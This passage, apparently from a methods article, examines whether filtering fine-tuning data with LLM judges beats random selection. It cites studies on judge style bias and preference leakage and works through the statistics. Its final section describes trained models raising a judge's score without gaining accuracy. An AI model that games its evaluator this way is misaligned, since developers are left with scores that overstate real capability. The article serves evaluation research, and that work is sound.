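| All data | 62.2 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

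The grouped selection beat random choice on MMLU. On the coding test HumanEval, it beat random choice with 25% of the data but did worse with 5%, so it isn't a reliable improvement either.

None of these scores came from a judge, and a judge may well score easy examples higher than difficult ones. But filtering by a judge's score can also distort the mix of topics. Developers can check for this by calculating the same divergence for the examples they keep and comparing it with that of a random sample of the same size. They need the comparison because even a random sample differs a little from the pool.

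### Filters that did better

Several of the judge-based filters described earlier beat random choice, including *AlpaGasus* in its original tests and *CROWDSELECT* with a small Llama model. The clearest large-scale success, RDS+, doesn't use a judge. It selects examples that a language model represents similarly to samples of the target tasks. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), RDS+ beat a balanced random selection at every size tested. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it scored 50.8, compared with 50.9 for all the data, and with more than a million it did better than the full pool. In the same study, random choice beat all but two of the selection methods.

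Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested a judge on records of a coding agent at work. Their judge, a model with 4 billion parameters that they call a critic, predicts whether the agent's code will survive into the final version of a project. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the records with the highest predictions, on a random set of the same size, and on 3,673 records whose code had actually survived in full. The models then tried to solve 500 real software problems:

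| Training data | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random records | 231 | 46.2% |
| Critic's choices | 239 | 47.8% |
| Code that survived | 252 | 50.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic identifies useful training examples. But its advantage over random choice is only eight problems, or 1.6 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

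√(2 × 0.47 × 0.53/500) = 3.2 points,

twice the size of the advantage.

Both models attempted the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise. The standard error then depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. If there were 100 of these, the standard error would be √100/500, or 2.0 points, and a gain of 1.6 points would still be well within chance. Eight more solved problems would be clear evidence only if the models' results differed on no more than about a dozen of the 500, which is unlikely for two separately trained agents. If they differed on 100 of every 500, developers would need about 6,000 problems for a good chance of detecting a gain of 1.6 points. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

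Selecting for code that survived gained 21 problems, or 4.2 points, over random selection, which would be about two standard errors if the results differed on 100 problems. This gain is more promising, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because only records that led to saved code can have a survival label, while the random set came from all the records. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing sessions that produced code at all. Drawing the random set from labelled records would have separated the two effects.

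The critic was much more useful for choosing among finished attempts. On problems where only some of eight attempts succeeded, it picked a correct one 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A judge can therefore be good at picking answers even when training a model on its picks has little effect.

### Mix high scores with random examples

Developers who worry about losing variety can make half of the training set high-scoring examples and choose the other half at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) compares this mixture with using only high-scoring examples. Each example was scored by how much a model's predictions for it changed after brief training on samples of the target task. The mixture did better in three of five instruction-tuning setups, and the high-scoring examples alone did better in the other two. These scores estimate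 the value of adding an example to a random set, so a mixture suits them better than it might suit a judge's scores.

Jain and colleagues also made an unusually fair comparison with random selection. They repeated each experiment ten times with new samples, kept the number of training steps constant, and tuned the learning rate for the random sets. Their scores favoured short examples, so they selected equal numbers from ten length bands.

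In the invented pool, combining the 10,000 highest-scoring examples with 10,000 random ones from the rest would raise average quality by 0.49 standard deviations and average length by 0.35. Keeping the top half of the pool would have almost the same effect on both. The mixture does not balance quality and length any better than the top half does, but it keeps some examples of every kind, including ones the judge scores very low.

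### Use a different examiner

If the filtering judge also evaluates the trained models, its biases affect both the choice of data and the results. A different judge may share those biases. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared rankings of eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two benchmarks with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard, which uses a judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with people's votes on Chatbot Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. With eight models these figures are rough, but they suggest that a judge's scores can agree with people's preferences and still be a poor measure of accuracy.

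Feuer and colleagues also had four judges give an overall verdict and separate marks for five criteria. Across the models they compared, the overall verdict had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. A judge that likes an answer may mark it up on every criterion, so these correlations don't prove that style decided the verdict. The researchers therefore changed one model's answers and measured how much of its score it lost:

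| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

GPT-4o mini was the judge, and current models probably notice more errors. Shortening may also have removed useful detail. Still, a developer who relied on this judge could have missed a serious loss of accuracy if the model's tone stayed the same.

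A judge may favor models trained on its own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the copies against each other.

Their leakage score takes the win rate that a copy gets from its own teacher and calculates by what percentage this exceeds the average of the win rates from both teachers. It then averages the result over the two copies. If each teacher gives its own copy a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives it 40%, the leakage score is 20%. Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores were:

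| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B copies | Qwen 2.5 14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero score in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, or that they are equally biased toward the same style. If they share a bias, replacing one with the other as examiner wouldn't reveal it.

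Leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the judge's own model. It was greatest in the smallest models, perhaps because they learn little from their training data except recurring features such as format. Li and colleagues varied which model wrote the training answers, not which one selected them, so their figures don't measure how large the effect would be for a filter. The mechanism is similar, because a filter also trains the model on answers with features the judge scores highly. If the judge also wrote most of the answers, as in the LLM-jp filter, the two effects could add up.

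For the final comparison, developers should use tests that a program can check wherever possible. For open-ended answers, they can have people carefully check a few hundred without knowing which model wrote each one. To cover more answers, they can use a judge from a model family that neither wrote nor scored the training data. Developers should also report average length and the other traits from the audit, so that readers can see what else changed.

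### How to read the results

| Result on outcome measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The judge's set beats both random sets and the longest responses | The scores selected for quality |
| The judge's set beats the ordinary random set but not the token-matched one | The model needed more text or more training steps |
| The longest responses do as well as the judge's set | Length is enough to explain the gain |
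| The banded set does as well as the judge's set, with shorter answers | The scores are useful, and their preference for length is not |
| The judge's set wins on some tests and loses to random on others | The filter may have changed the mix of topics |
| No set clearly beats random | The filter selected little quality, the model didn't learn it, or the test was too small |

Carefully labeling the kept examples and the pool helps separate the explanations in the last row. The problem is the judge if the kept examples are hardly better than the pool, and transmission from the data to the model if they are much better but the model isn't. Developers should check the uncertainty before drawing either conclusion. A difference of one point with a standard error of three is compatible with both a useful filter and a harmful one.

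The most misleading pattern is a judge's score that rises while the outcome measures stay flat. Feuer and colleagues found this when they followed supervised fine-tuning with preference fine-tuning:

| Starting model's fine-tuning data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
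| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

In all three models, the judge's score rose and knowledge fell slightly. The judge's score more than doubled for two of them. The only substantial gain on any other measure was in safety, for the Magpie model.

After filtering, the same pattern usually means that the model has learned to produce what the judge scores highly without becoming more accurate. The model could also have become clearer or more helpful in ways the outcome tests don't measure. To find out, developers can have people compare answers of similar length from the models trained on filtered and randomly selected data. If people see no difference either, the higher score isn't a reason to use the filter.
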